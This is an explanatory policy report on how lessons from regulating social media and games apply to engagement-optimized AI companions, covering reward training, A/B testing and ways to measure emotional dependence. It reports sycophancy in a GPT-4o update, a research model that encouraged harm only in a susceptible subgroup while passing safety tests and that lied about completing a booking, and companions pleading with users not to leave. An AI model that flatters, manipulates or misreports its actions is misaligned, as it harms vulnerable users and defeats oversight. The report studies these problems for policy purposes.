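# What the regulation of social media and games teaches about governing AI companions built to keep users engaged

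## Feeds, games and AI companions: what is being regulated

An AI companion is a conversational AI that a company offers, or a person uses, for an ongoing personal relationship such as friendship, romance or emotional support. The user types or speaks, a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text) generates a reply, and the exchange can continue for months. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. Many people also use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT in much the same way.

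Legislators in over 30 US states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed one by the end of July, according to *AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), a study by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature. The European Union has no law specific to companions, but *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026) notes that the EU's general laws on AI, online platforms and data protection may apply.

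For about fifteen years, governments have tried to limit the harm from social media and online games, whose makers, like those of AI companions, profit from holding people's attention. The shared worry is engagement optimization, which means choosing or training a product's behaviour to raise measured use, such as time spent, messages sent or return visits. How much of the earlier experience applies to AI companions depends first on what these businesses sell.

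### How each product earns money

A feed is a stream of posts or videos that software selects and orders for each user. The company that runs it sells advertisers space between the posts. The longer a user scrolls, the more ads the company can show and the more data it collects to help target later ones. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned 99% of its $164.5 billion revenue in 2024 from advertising, according to *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank.

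Free-to-play games cost nothing to download, but their publishers sell things inside the game, such as costumes, extra lives, in-game currency and loot boxes, which have random contents. Many players never pay, and those who stop playing won't buy anything. Publishers therefore track retention, the share of users who return after a set period such as a day or a month.

Companion apps typically give away a basic version and charge a subscription for a fuller one. Comparisons with social media tend to miss how this changes the provider's incentive. Every reply uses computing power, so a subscriber who chats for five hours a day costs more to serve than one who chats for ten minutes, but pays the same. The provider's income depends on whether subscribers renew, so long sessions matter mainly insofar as they build the habit or attachment that brings people back.

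Emotional attachment has particular commercial value for AI companions because they lack the network of friends that keeps people on social media. Someone who leaves a social network loses touch with friends there, so people stay even as the service gets worse. Goutbeek argues that attachment can keep chatbot users in the same way, and points to two episodes. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model and brought it back within days after protests from users who had bonded with it. Replika removed erotic roleplay, some users reacted as if they had lost a partner, and the company reversed course. The episodes are good evidence that attachment can be strong enough to change a company's decisions, but weaker evidence that either company set out to create it to keep users.

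Advertising is now reaching conversational AI too. *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief by Bernstein (2026), says that companies offering AI companions are increasingly turning to ads. The largest case is an assistant, ChatGPT, where OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026. By the end of August, the ad business was running at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by October, when ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users. Only people on the Free and Go plans see the ads; OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) lists the Plus, Pro and Enterprise plans as ad-free.

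The system chooses ads based on the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, on the person's wider use of ChatGPT. OpenAI says that it labels ads clearly, that they don't influence answers, and that advertisers can't see private conversations. Goutbeek is sceptical because Facebook once made similar promises about user control, which weakened as its revenue grew. Even if OpenAI keeps its word completely, more conversations still create more places to put ads, which is the same incentive that shaped social media feeds.

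For now, advertising is a small part of OpenAI's business. *챗GPT, 200일 만에 연간 환산 광고매출 10억달러 돌파* (정, 2026) puts it at 2.5% of the company's annualized revenue of $40 billion. Meta's advertising revenue in 2024 was more than 160 times OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue. Rules should still allow for the possibility that ChatGPT comes to depend on advertising.

### Dedicated companions and assistants used as companions

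A dedicated companion is easy to recognise from its marketing. The company advertises friendship, romance or support from a character the user picks or designs, often with a face and a voice, while the maker of an assistant advertises help with tasks. The distinction matters because a law has to define which products it covers, and many of the state bills in 2026 covered only dedicated companions.

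Most AI companionship seems to happen on general-purpose chatbots, not on apps marketed for it. JCOTS cites a 2025 British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds in which 79% had used an AI companion and the favourite "companion" was ChatGPT. It also cites the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that only 5% of people who turn to AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship. In the United States, 59% of teenagers used ChatGPT in 2025 and 9% used Character.AI, which has since closed open-ended chat to minors.

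The two kinds of product are also converging. Bernstein finds companion features inside ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI. Goutbeek notes that many people who come to rely on an AI as a friend or therapist began with ordinary productivity tasks and extended their trust from there. JCOTS concluded from such evidence that the distinction between "AI companions" and chatbots that people happen to use for companionship is not meaningful for policy.

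JCOTS reports a test in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to simulated adolescent health emergencies more than 80% of the time, while dedicated companions did so only 22% of the time. A law confined to dedicated companions would reach the products that did worse on that test but miss most of the use of chatbots for companionship. A law that covers every chatbot would mostly regulate homework and search.

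Estimates of how many people are involved depend heavily on the survey question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by the polling organisation Pew Research Center. It found that 49% use chatbots, about a quarter use them daily, and 44% use ChatGPT. Personal uses were much rarer. Pew Research Center (2026) put similar questions to US teenagers in autumn 2025. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey by the polling company Gallup of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries.

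| Who answered | What they reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Use chatbots for companionship | 4% | Pew Research Center |
| US adults | Use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% | Pew Research Center |
| US adults under 30 | Use chatbots for emotional support or advice | about 20% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| US teenagers, 13–17 | Have used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% | Pew Research Center |
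| US teenagers, 13–17 | Have used chatbots for casual conversation | 16% | Pew Research Center |
| People aged 15–22, 16 countries | Have used AI as a companion | 33% | Gault |
| US teenagers, 13–17 | Have ever used an AI companion | 72% | JCOTS, citing Common Sense Media |

The 72% figure calls for the most caution because it counts anyone who has ever tried such a product. Bernstein reports that 33% of teenagers in the same survey had used one for personal interaction such as emotional support, friendship or romance. The 4% of US adults is a small share, but it amounts to roughly ten million people.

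Heavy use is harder to measure. Goutbeek reports that the average user spends 93 minutes a day on Character.AI, nearly eight times the length of an average ChatGPT session. A person can have several ChatGPT sessions in a day, so the gap in daily use may well be smaller.

Survey evidence also suggests that not every young chatbot user is dependent on the product. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) draws on a national survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Among the teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly, but only 11% of teenage users enjoyed it "a lot". When asked for the one platform they could not live without, 4% of the young people named ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers named YouTube. Most of them may use a chatbot more like a search engine than a feed. Enjoyment is an imperfect guide,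 though, because people can compulsively use something they don't much like.

### How a companion differs from a feed

On a feed, other people make most of the content and the company's software decides what each user sees. A companion's provider runs the model that writes every reply. This gives the provider far more control over what the user reads and removes the defence that somebody else wrote it. The control is incomplete because a model's replies vary and, as JCOTS points out, even its developers cannot predict how it will answer a given message.

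Conversations with a companion are also one to one, and normally only the user and the provider see them. On a social network, a researcher can open an account and look at what it recommends, and a harmful post usually has more than one viewer. Goutbeek counts this privacy among the main obstacles to enforcing existing European law, along with the uneven distribution of harms, since a product can be harmless for most users and dangerous for a few.

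A feed records what a person watched and uses it to rank the next video, while a companion can store what the person said about a divorce or a diagnosis and bring it up the following week. This memory makes the companion more useful. It also makes the companion harder to leave, because a rival's product would start without that history.

The last difference is that companion software can produce expressions of affection and need, which have no real counterpart in a feed that holds users with the next video. Bernstein describes products that speak in a human voice, keep up a consistent personality with an invented past, and generate pleas when the user tries to leave. It is an empirical question whether such messages cause emotional dependence, meaning reliance on an AI that a user cannot easily reduce and that displaces other relationships or functioning.

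### The argument for borrowing old rules

Governments have tried several kinds of rules for feeds and games. Some restrict features that encourage compulsive use or prohibit dark patterns, which are interfaces or messages that deceive or manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. Gambling regulators have acted against loot boxes, and some countries make publishers disclose the odds. Other laws cap playing time or set a minimum age. These depend on age assurance, which is any method of estimating or verifying a user's age. Design codes set standards for services that children are likely to use. A duty of care requires a company to assess foreseeable harm from its service and take reasonable steps to reduce it. In the United States, Congress has passed no law specific to social media, but families, school districts and state attorneys general have sued, often arguing that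 a platform's design is itself defective.

The case for applying any of these to AI companions rests on four premises:

1. AI companions share the feature that the earlier rule acted on.
2. The earlier rule made companies change their products.
3. The change reduced harm.
4. The rule can survive legal challenge, and authorities can enforce it against companies and users who try to get round it.

The first question about any rule is whether it covers AI companions. That depends on both the wording of the statute and the features of the product. Of the two bills that Virginia's legislature sent to JCOTS for study, one defined a companion chatbot by traits such as retained memory and unprompted questions, while the other used a definition broad enough to include general-purpose chatbots. Product features matter because a rule may ban something that companions lack, such as autoplay, which does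 not exist in a text chat. The nearest equivalent is probably a reply that ends with a question designed to keep the conversation going, and legislators would have to decide whether to treat it as autoplay.

Checking compliance means finding out whether firms changed their products. An inspector can often do this for a feed by looking at it, for example to see whether autoplay is on by default. Checking whether a model has become less flattering takes many test conversations, and the next update may invalidate the result.

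There is little evidence from social media on effect, meaning whether regulation reduced harm. JCOTS describes the research linking social media to young people's mental health as still debated and largely inconclusive about cause and effect across whole populations. A 2019 review of more than 80 earlier reviews and studies found a small negative correlation in a field with much weak research. If researchers struggle to measure the harm, they will struggle at least as much to measure a reduction in it. JCOTS still recommends legislation, arguing that the worst individual cases are severe, that voluntary commitments by social media companies largely failed, and that harm accumulates while legislators wait for proof. Opponents reply that restrictions also harm people. As Goutbeek observes, a companion that replaces time with friends is worrying, but one that replaces time alone or on a waiting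 list for therapy may do some good, and a rule that removes it could leave its user worse off.

A durable rule survives legal challenges and is hard to evade. Courts can strike down laws that restrict speech, which is a risk for rules on AI companions because the product consists of words. Users can also get around a rule. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet the Youth AI Safety Institute found that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, including 36% of 9-year-olds.

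A rule can pass one of these tests and fail another. Both Virginia bills would have required a notice every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human. That rule would clearly cover companions, and companies could comply cheaply and visibly, but it might do nothing for a user who already knows the companion is software and is attached to it anyway. A strict ban, by contrast, could have a large effect for a year before a court blocks it with an injunction.

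A rule's failure on games or feeds does not show that it would fail on companions. A time limit on a single game may achieve little because the player opens a different one. Someone attached to one companion that stores a year of shared history has no close substitute, so the same limit could affect them much more, whether it helps or harms them.

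## Engagement optimization as something law can target

Engagement optimization requires a measurement of use, some alternatives to choose between, and a procedure that favours whichever alternative scores highest. The measurement might be how many messages users send or how many users return the next day. The alternatives might be two versions of a model or four drafts of one reply. A company that counts its daily users is optimizing for engagement only if the count affects what users get.

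Legislators can regulate the objective, features or outcomes of engagement optimization. The objective is the measurement that developers train or select a system to raise, and a law on companions might forbid training them for return visits. Features are the parts of a product that users see and operate, such as autoplay, streak counters or a memory of past chats, and a law might require companies to switch off a companion's memory for children. For a chatbot, outcomes are the replies it produces and their effects on users, and a law might forbid replies that make users feel guilty for leaving.

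The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, combines rules on product features with rules on outcomes. Under Article 14, providers of chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 does not expressly address model training, although training can produce the agreeable, empathic replies that make a chatbot feel like a friend. Whether that gap matters depends on how the training works.

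### How a feed optimizes

When someone opens a feed, the software gathers candidate posts, usually far more than the person could read. A model trained on past behaviour then estimates how likely this user is to react to each post in various ways. The company gives each reaction a weight, and the software adds up the results. In simplified form:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

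The highest-scoring posts go to the top. The user's reactions to them become new training data, and the cycle repeats. Facebook's recommendation model is a well-known example of learning from such signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025), a paper from Meta, describes clicks, views and likes as noisy but scalable proxies for what people prefer.

A short list of weights therefore defines much of a feed's objective. If a company triples the weight on comments, posts that start arguments will probably rank higher, even though nobody wrote a rule to promote them. An inspector who obtained the weights could learn much about what the company was trying to increase.

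### How a chatbot optimizes

A chatbot has no stock of posts to rank, so its developers have to influence the text the model generates. They usually do this in three steps.

1. They collect data about replies. Paid annotators may compare two replies and pick the better one, or users may press thumbs-up, ask for a different reply, carry on chatting or come back the next day.
2. They train a reward model, a separate model that reads a conversation and a possible reply and produces a score. With comparison data, they commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Equal scores imply an even split, and a one-point lead implies that 73% of people prefer A.
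3. They use the scores. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot drafts N replies and the user sees only the top scorer. In reinforcement learning, the developers change the model itself so that high-scoring replies become more likely.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the standard idealized result of that last method. The new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × reward), where β is the strength of the optimization. Training makes some replies more common and others rarer, and a small difference in reward can have a large effect when β is high.

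Developers can also optimize for engagement without a reward model. In an A/B test, they give two finished versions to random groups of users and release the one with the better engagement figures. This matters for legal drafting because a company could keep engagement data out of training and still choose every release by how well it retains users.

### What companies have published

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its researchers were unusually open about wanting to make the chatbots more engaging so that users would stay. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) measured retention on the thirtieth day after a user's first conversation. Waiting a month for every label would have been slow, so they trained reward models on quicker signals from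 50 million partial conversations, including whether the user kept talking and whether the user pressed the button for a different reply.

The chatbot was a 6-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, that the team had fine-tuned on novels. It drafted four replies at each turn, and a reward model picked one. The researchers followed separate groups of new users for thirty days and compared them with a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

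| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Avoiding replies that people wanted to replace barely lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much. A law aimed at long sessions would target something different from one aimed at return visits. Some of the retention gain also seems to have come from removing bad replies, which most users would welcome. The study measured length, retries and retention, but not whether anyone was better off. The paper is unfinished, with an "X" where some numbers should be, but the retention gains are several times larger than their stated margins of about 4.5 points.

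Meta has since reported a much larger programme. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of a model that they "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". The model runs the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, they tested eight new versions on randomly chosen users for seven days each. They measured breadth, which is roughly how regularly people used the characters, and depth, which is how much the people who used the characters at all used them. Seven of the eight versions raised both. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

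Meta's main reward signal came from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. User behaviour played a smaller part, with predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up helping the team select training examples. Nie and colleagues decided against using those predictions directly in reinforcement learning. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so training on that signal would have made the model sycophantic, or inclined to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A statute that banned training on users' behaviour would not have covered Meta's main signal.

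The team also found that it could optimize too hard. On user conversations, the reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but real users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta afterwards tried to keep the share of such wins below 65%. This safeguard is sensible, but it protects the engagement metric, and a regulator can't use it to assess users' welfare.

Training on some forms of user feedback can shorten conversations. Han and colleagues trained versions of the Meta AI assistant to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. The most aggressive version earned 28% more hearts, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Because users often give a heart to a warm goodbye, the model began ending conversations without reason. The share of replies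 containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and follow-up questions fell by about half. Legislators who treat "training on user feedback" as one practice would be grouping systems that prolong conversations with systems that shorten them.

### Illustrative example: two ways to say good night

The numbers in this example are invented. A user tells a companion that it is time for bed. Reply A wishes the user good night. Reply B adds that the companion will be lonely until tomorrow. Of the users who receive reply A, 50% return the next day, compared with 54% of those who receive reply B. Before optimization, the model writes reply B 5% of the time.

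The developers train a reward model to predict whether users return the next day. With about 1,250 past conversations of each kind, a four-percentage-point gap in return rates is twice its standard error, so a popular app would have more than enough data to detect it. The reward model scores reply B higher because users tend to return slightly more often after replies like it, and nothing in the data marks B as manipulative.

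The app now drafts four replies and shows the one that scores highest. It shows reply B whenever at least one of the four drafts is a B, which happens 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). The developers retrain the model on the replies the app showed and repeat the process. B's share rises to 56% in the second round and 96% in the third, and next-day returns climb from 50.2% to 53.8%. Everyone involved can truthfully say that they only selected replies by whether users came back.

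In real systems, a single reply rarely has such a clear effect on whether a user returns the next day, and Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to model than an immediate reaction. The pleas that some companions generate when a user tries to leave may not have arisen this way.

A rule against training for next-day returns would remove the pressure towards reply B. A feature rule would have little to restrict, because the product is an ordinary text chat. An outcome rule could ban reply B, but training for next-day returns would then favour the next most effective reply, perhaps a promise to reveal a secret tomorrow, and regulators would have to keep adding to the list of banned replies.

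### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user could make sycophancy worse in some cases.

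OpenAI's checks before release did not stop it from launching a sycophantic model. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company launched the model because of the positive user signals, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

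A *New York Times* investigation added a commercial explanation. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of the investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success by the time of the April update. A version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. According to the summary, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025, and the company aimed to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

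OpenAI's account and the newspaper's are compatible. OpenAI lists usage patterns among its A/B metrics but does not single out return visits. If the newspaper is right, thumbs-up ratings shaped the model in training and return rates helped OpenAI select it for release. An auditor who examined only the training rewards would then have missed the role of return rates.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could be an improvement, depending on how the company measures satisfaction. Han and colleagues, for example, list retention and engagement among the long-term satisfaction metrics they hope to optimize. If OpenAI measured satisfaction that way, the promised change would be another form of engagement optimization.

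### When only some users are susceptible

Many people noticed the GPT-4o problem within days. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) suggests that user feedback can also produce harm that is much harder to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot as they would to a therapist, and some rewarded it for encouraging behavior such as drug use or violence.

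When only 2% of the simulated users gave such ratings, the trained model still encouraged harmful behaviour in that group while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. It identified them from cues in their background. The researchers had described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when that description was removed.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better but had side effects. In a setting where the chatbot's attempts to book a ticket failed, the chatbot trained on unfiltered data lied about having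 made the booking, while the one trained on filtered data steered users away from booking.

The researchers built these simulations to contain exploitable feedback, so the results show that the mechanism is possible but give little evidence of how often it occurs in commercial products. They also show that large A/B tests like Meta's can miss a small group of users who are doing badly, because the average over all users can still look excellent.

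### Three hard cases

If students keep using an AI tutor because it works, a company that releases whichever version has the best retention may well be selecting better teaching. A blanket ban on optimizing for engagement would forbid this. Once students master the subject, though, they leave, so a tutor that always left them needing one more hint could retain more people than one that taught them fully. Regulators could check whether students' test results rise along with retention, but companions have no agreed equivalent of a test.

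*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between what people want now and what they want to want. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop smoking. Retention data record that the smoker came back for another cigarette, but not the wish to quit.

Goutbeek proposes that the EU restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. This would remove an incentive to hold users' attention, but a company that sells subscriptions would still want users to renew. ChatGPT carried no ads in April 2025, when return rates were reportedly already among its main measures of success. A rule that applied only to advertising-funded products would have missed the best-documented failure so far.

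The hardest case is a model that has no engagement target but becomes sycophantic through ordinary preference training, because human annotators like agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a 2026 audit framework, describes an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that annotators were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's views. A reward model trained on such choices will tend to score agreement highly.

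Shapira and colleagues worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. They took prompts in which the user holds a false belief and divided the possible replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. Under light optimization, agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can be enough, even if correcting replies have the higher average. The effect nearly vanishes if the original model almost always gives the same type of answer, since there is little variation to select from. In their experiments, reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration.

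So a chatbot's sycophancy does not prove that its maker was pursuing engagement. A rule on engagement objectives would not apply to this model, but a rule on sycophantic replies would, whatever the cause. Knox and colleagues list misaligned objectives as one possible cause of harmful traits in AI companions, alongside others such as training data, commercial incentives and short product cycles. They describe their causal map as speculative, but it gives good reason to doubt that fixing the objective would eliminate all of these traits.

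### Banning or auditing the objective

A ban could name the forbidden targets, such as time spent, messages sent and return visits. If it covered release decisions as well as training, it would apply to Chai's reward models, Meta's A/B tests and the reported choice of "HH". But companies could comply on paper by switching to a related measurement. Han and colleagues found that a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of a new user's replies that earned a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week. A developer forbidden to train for retention could train for hearts instead and might keep some of the effect on retention.

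Legislators could respond by banning optimization for any proxy for engagement. That would be harder to evade, but it could also cover thumbs-up ratings and annotators' preferences, which developers rely on to make models useful.

Companies would also object that retention measures quality, and the published results partly support them. In the Chai study, adding one second of delay cut conversation length by 3%. While working on engagement, Meta's team fixed a fault that made its model answer Hindi speakers in English, cutting such replies from 75% to 1.5% of cases on a difficult test set. Unnecessary refusals in user conversations fell from over 20% to under 5%. People return to products that work, so a developer who could not track whether users return would find some of these faults more slowly.

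But people also return to products that do them no good. Goutbeek cites a randomized trial with 3,532 participants in which relationship-oriented AI increased emotional attachment. Participants assigned to use AI more frequently reported no measurable improvement in well-being, yet they expressed a stronger desire to use it. Usefulness, attachment and habit all affect retention, and regulators cannot tell them apart from the retention rate alone. This makes a general ban on optimizing for engagement hard to justify for assistants. A ban is easier to defend for companions offered to children, where legislators may accept a somewhat worse product in exchange for removing the incentive to keep children engaged.

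A less demanding rule would require audits, for which a company would have to record its reward signals, their weights, the source of the data, the results of A/B tests and the reasons for each release, and show these records to a regulator. Compliance should be fairly easy to check, because developers need most of this information for their work, and the papers from Chai and Meta already contain much of it. Such a rule may also be easier to defend in court than a ban on particular replies, since it does not prohibit any output.

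Its effect on harm is less certain. An auditor could use the records to identify a company that selects for return visits, but would miss sycophancy that came from annotators' ordinary preferences. The auditor would still have to test the model's replies, and the experiments by Williams and colleagues imply that general benchmarks are not enough. The tests would need conversations like those used in training, which outsiders normally cannot get. Even with such conversations, automated judges in the experiments often missed the subtler manipulation.

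Sycophancy scores may also penalize useful qualities in a chatbot's replies. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) examined replies to a popular set of moral-advice questions. The replies that counted as more socially sycophantic were also more receptive, meaning they had qualities known to improve conversations between people who disagree. A company under pressure to lower its score might therefore make its chatbot colder without making it more honest.

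Publishing the audit results would probably not protect users by itself. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people using language models for emotional support, reports that focus group participants who recognised overt sycophancy still felt drawn to it. The published results would be more useful to regulators, journalists and competitors.

Another option is to allow engagement as a goal but limit it. Han and colleagues suggest counting the reward for hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, so that the model cannot trade helpfulness for hearts. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic, while changing the rest of its behaviour as little as possible. *Position* (2026) goes further and calls for models to be optimized for human well-being instead of short-term approval.

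The law could adopt the more modest version and let a company use retention to choose between models if it also showed, on a separate measure, that the chosen model left users no worse off, including small groups that an average can hide. This would allow the effective tutor and would probably have stopped the GPT-4o update. For a companion, the separate measure would have to detect emotional dependence, and Roeingh notes that the boundary between attachment and dependence is far from clear.

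## Emotional dependence: what it is and how it is measured

Users are emotionally dependent on a companion when they rely on it emotionally, cannot easily reduce that reliance, and let it displace other relationships or functioning. Someone who talks to a companion every evening but happily skips it when friends visit relies on it without being dependent. They would be dependent if they kept cancelling on friends to talk to it and had tried and failed to cut down.

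Researchers have not agreed on this or any other definition. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably, sometimes without defining any of them. The review separates emotional dependence from behavioural addiction and from cognitive reliance, in which people hand their thinking over to the software. A student who can no longer write an essay without ChatGPT may have a real problem, but it would be cognitive reliance rather than emotional dependence.

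### Attachment, habit, heavy use and addiction

Attachment is an emotional bond. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) applies to chatbots the theory that people become attached to partners they see as safe and reliable. A companion that answers at any hour and never shows annoyance can easily seem to be both. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* assesses dependence by how strongly a person relies on the conversations to manage distress and whether they stay in control of their use.

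People can become attached to an AI without becoming dependent on it. In a five-week experiment in 2024, participants who talked to an AI daily about topics such as stress and personal struggles grew more attached to it but reported no measurable rise in dependency (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*).

A habit is something a person does with little thought, with or without any feeling for the product. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day randomized trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

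Heavy use alone is a poor indicator of harm. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that intensely involved game players had better psychosocial outcomes than lonely people who played casually.

Behavioural addiction is a much stronger claim. The psychologist Mark Griffiths lists six components:

- salience, when the activity dominates a person's thoughts
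- mood modification, when the person uses it to change how they feel
- tolerance, a need for more of it to get the same effect
- withdrawal, or distress when it stops
- conflict with the rest of life
- relapse after trying to cut down

Problem gaming already has official diagnostic criteria, which *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The American psychiatric manual DSM-5 lists nine signs of internet gaming disorder and requires at least five within 12 months. The criteria in the World Health Organization's ICD-11 are impaired control, growing priority over other activities, and continued play despite negative consequences.

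Chatbot addiction has no consensus definition. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a critical review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that people form meaningful bonds with these products but thought the studies did not show either true attachment or a distinct addiction. Describing a user as emotionally dependent is a more modest claim than describing them as addicted, since a dependent user need not show tolerance or relapse.

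### What the scales ask

Researchers usually measure dependence with questionnaires, and the results depend heavily on the questions. Fang's team used a five-point scale that covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. They separately measured problematic use, meaning excessive and compulsive use with negative consequences. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a 20-item scale for Chinese students that covers loss of control, withdrawal, mood modification and negative impacts. The 22-item scale in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* includes a statement about trying to use AI less without lasting success, which is close to the "cannot easily reduce" part of the definition.

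Some items on dependence scales count a benefit as a symptom. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) translates a scale whose section on relationship dependency includes "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". Another item is that the AI makes socializing more engaging. A person might agree with both because the AI has made their life better, even if they don't depend on it.

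The scales may also miss some people who are dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) reports that young adults who described themselves as dependent on AI chatbots disagreed, on average, with the items on a dependence scale. The scale may not capture what they mean by dependence, or they may be using the word loosely.

There is also no agreed score at which dependence begins. The eight-item scale in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* has no clinical cut-off. Suh and her co-authors changed an existing scale so much that their scores are not comparable with published thresholds. A regulator could use such scales to compare the users of two versions of a companion, but not to count dependent people.

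### Testing the definition on three users

A woman whose husband died in the spring might talk every night to a chatbot that imitates him. If she thinks about it for much of the day and would be distressed to lose it, she would score high on most scales, but grief alone could produce the same answers. Whether she meets the definition depends on whether she could cut back, and whether she has stopped seeing friends because of the chatbot or because she is grieving. One questionnaire is not enough to establish this, though several over a year might be.

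Knox and colleagues also consider it a problem that relationships with AI companions have no natural endpoint. One defunct startup, Eternime, tried to build replicas of the dead that would "live forever". Knox and colleagues count a companion as harmful if it leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. So the chatbot could be better for the widow than no chatbot and still harm her, if a version that encouraged her to see other people would have served her better.

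A man with multiple sclerosis who rarely leaves home might talk to a companion for four hours a day. Knox and colleagues note that even simple voice agents can serve as assistive technology for people with his condition. He would find the companion hard to give up, as he would a wheelchair, but it has displaced little because he had little company to begin with. Under the definition, he is attached and a heavy user, but not dependent. He would become dependent if he began turning away the volunteer who visits him each week.

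His case also shows a weakness in the definition. A companion can displace few relationships if the user has few, so the most isolated users are the least likely to count as dependent, even though they may suffer most if the provider withdraws the product.

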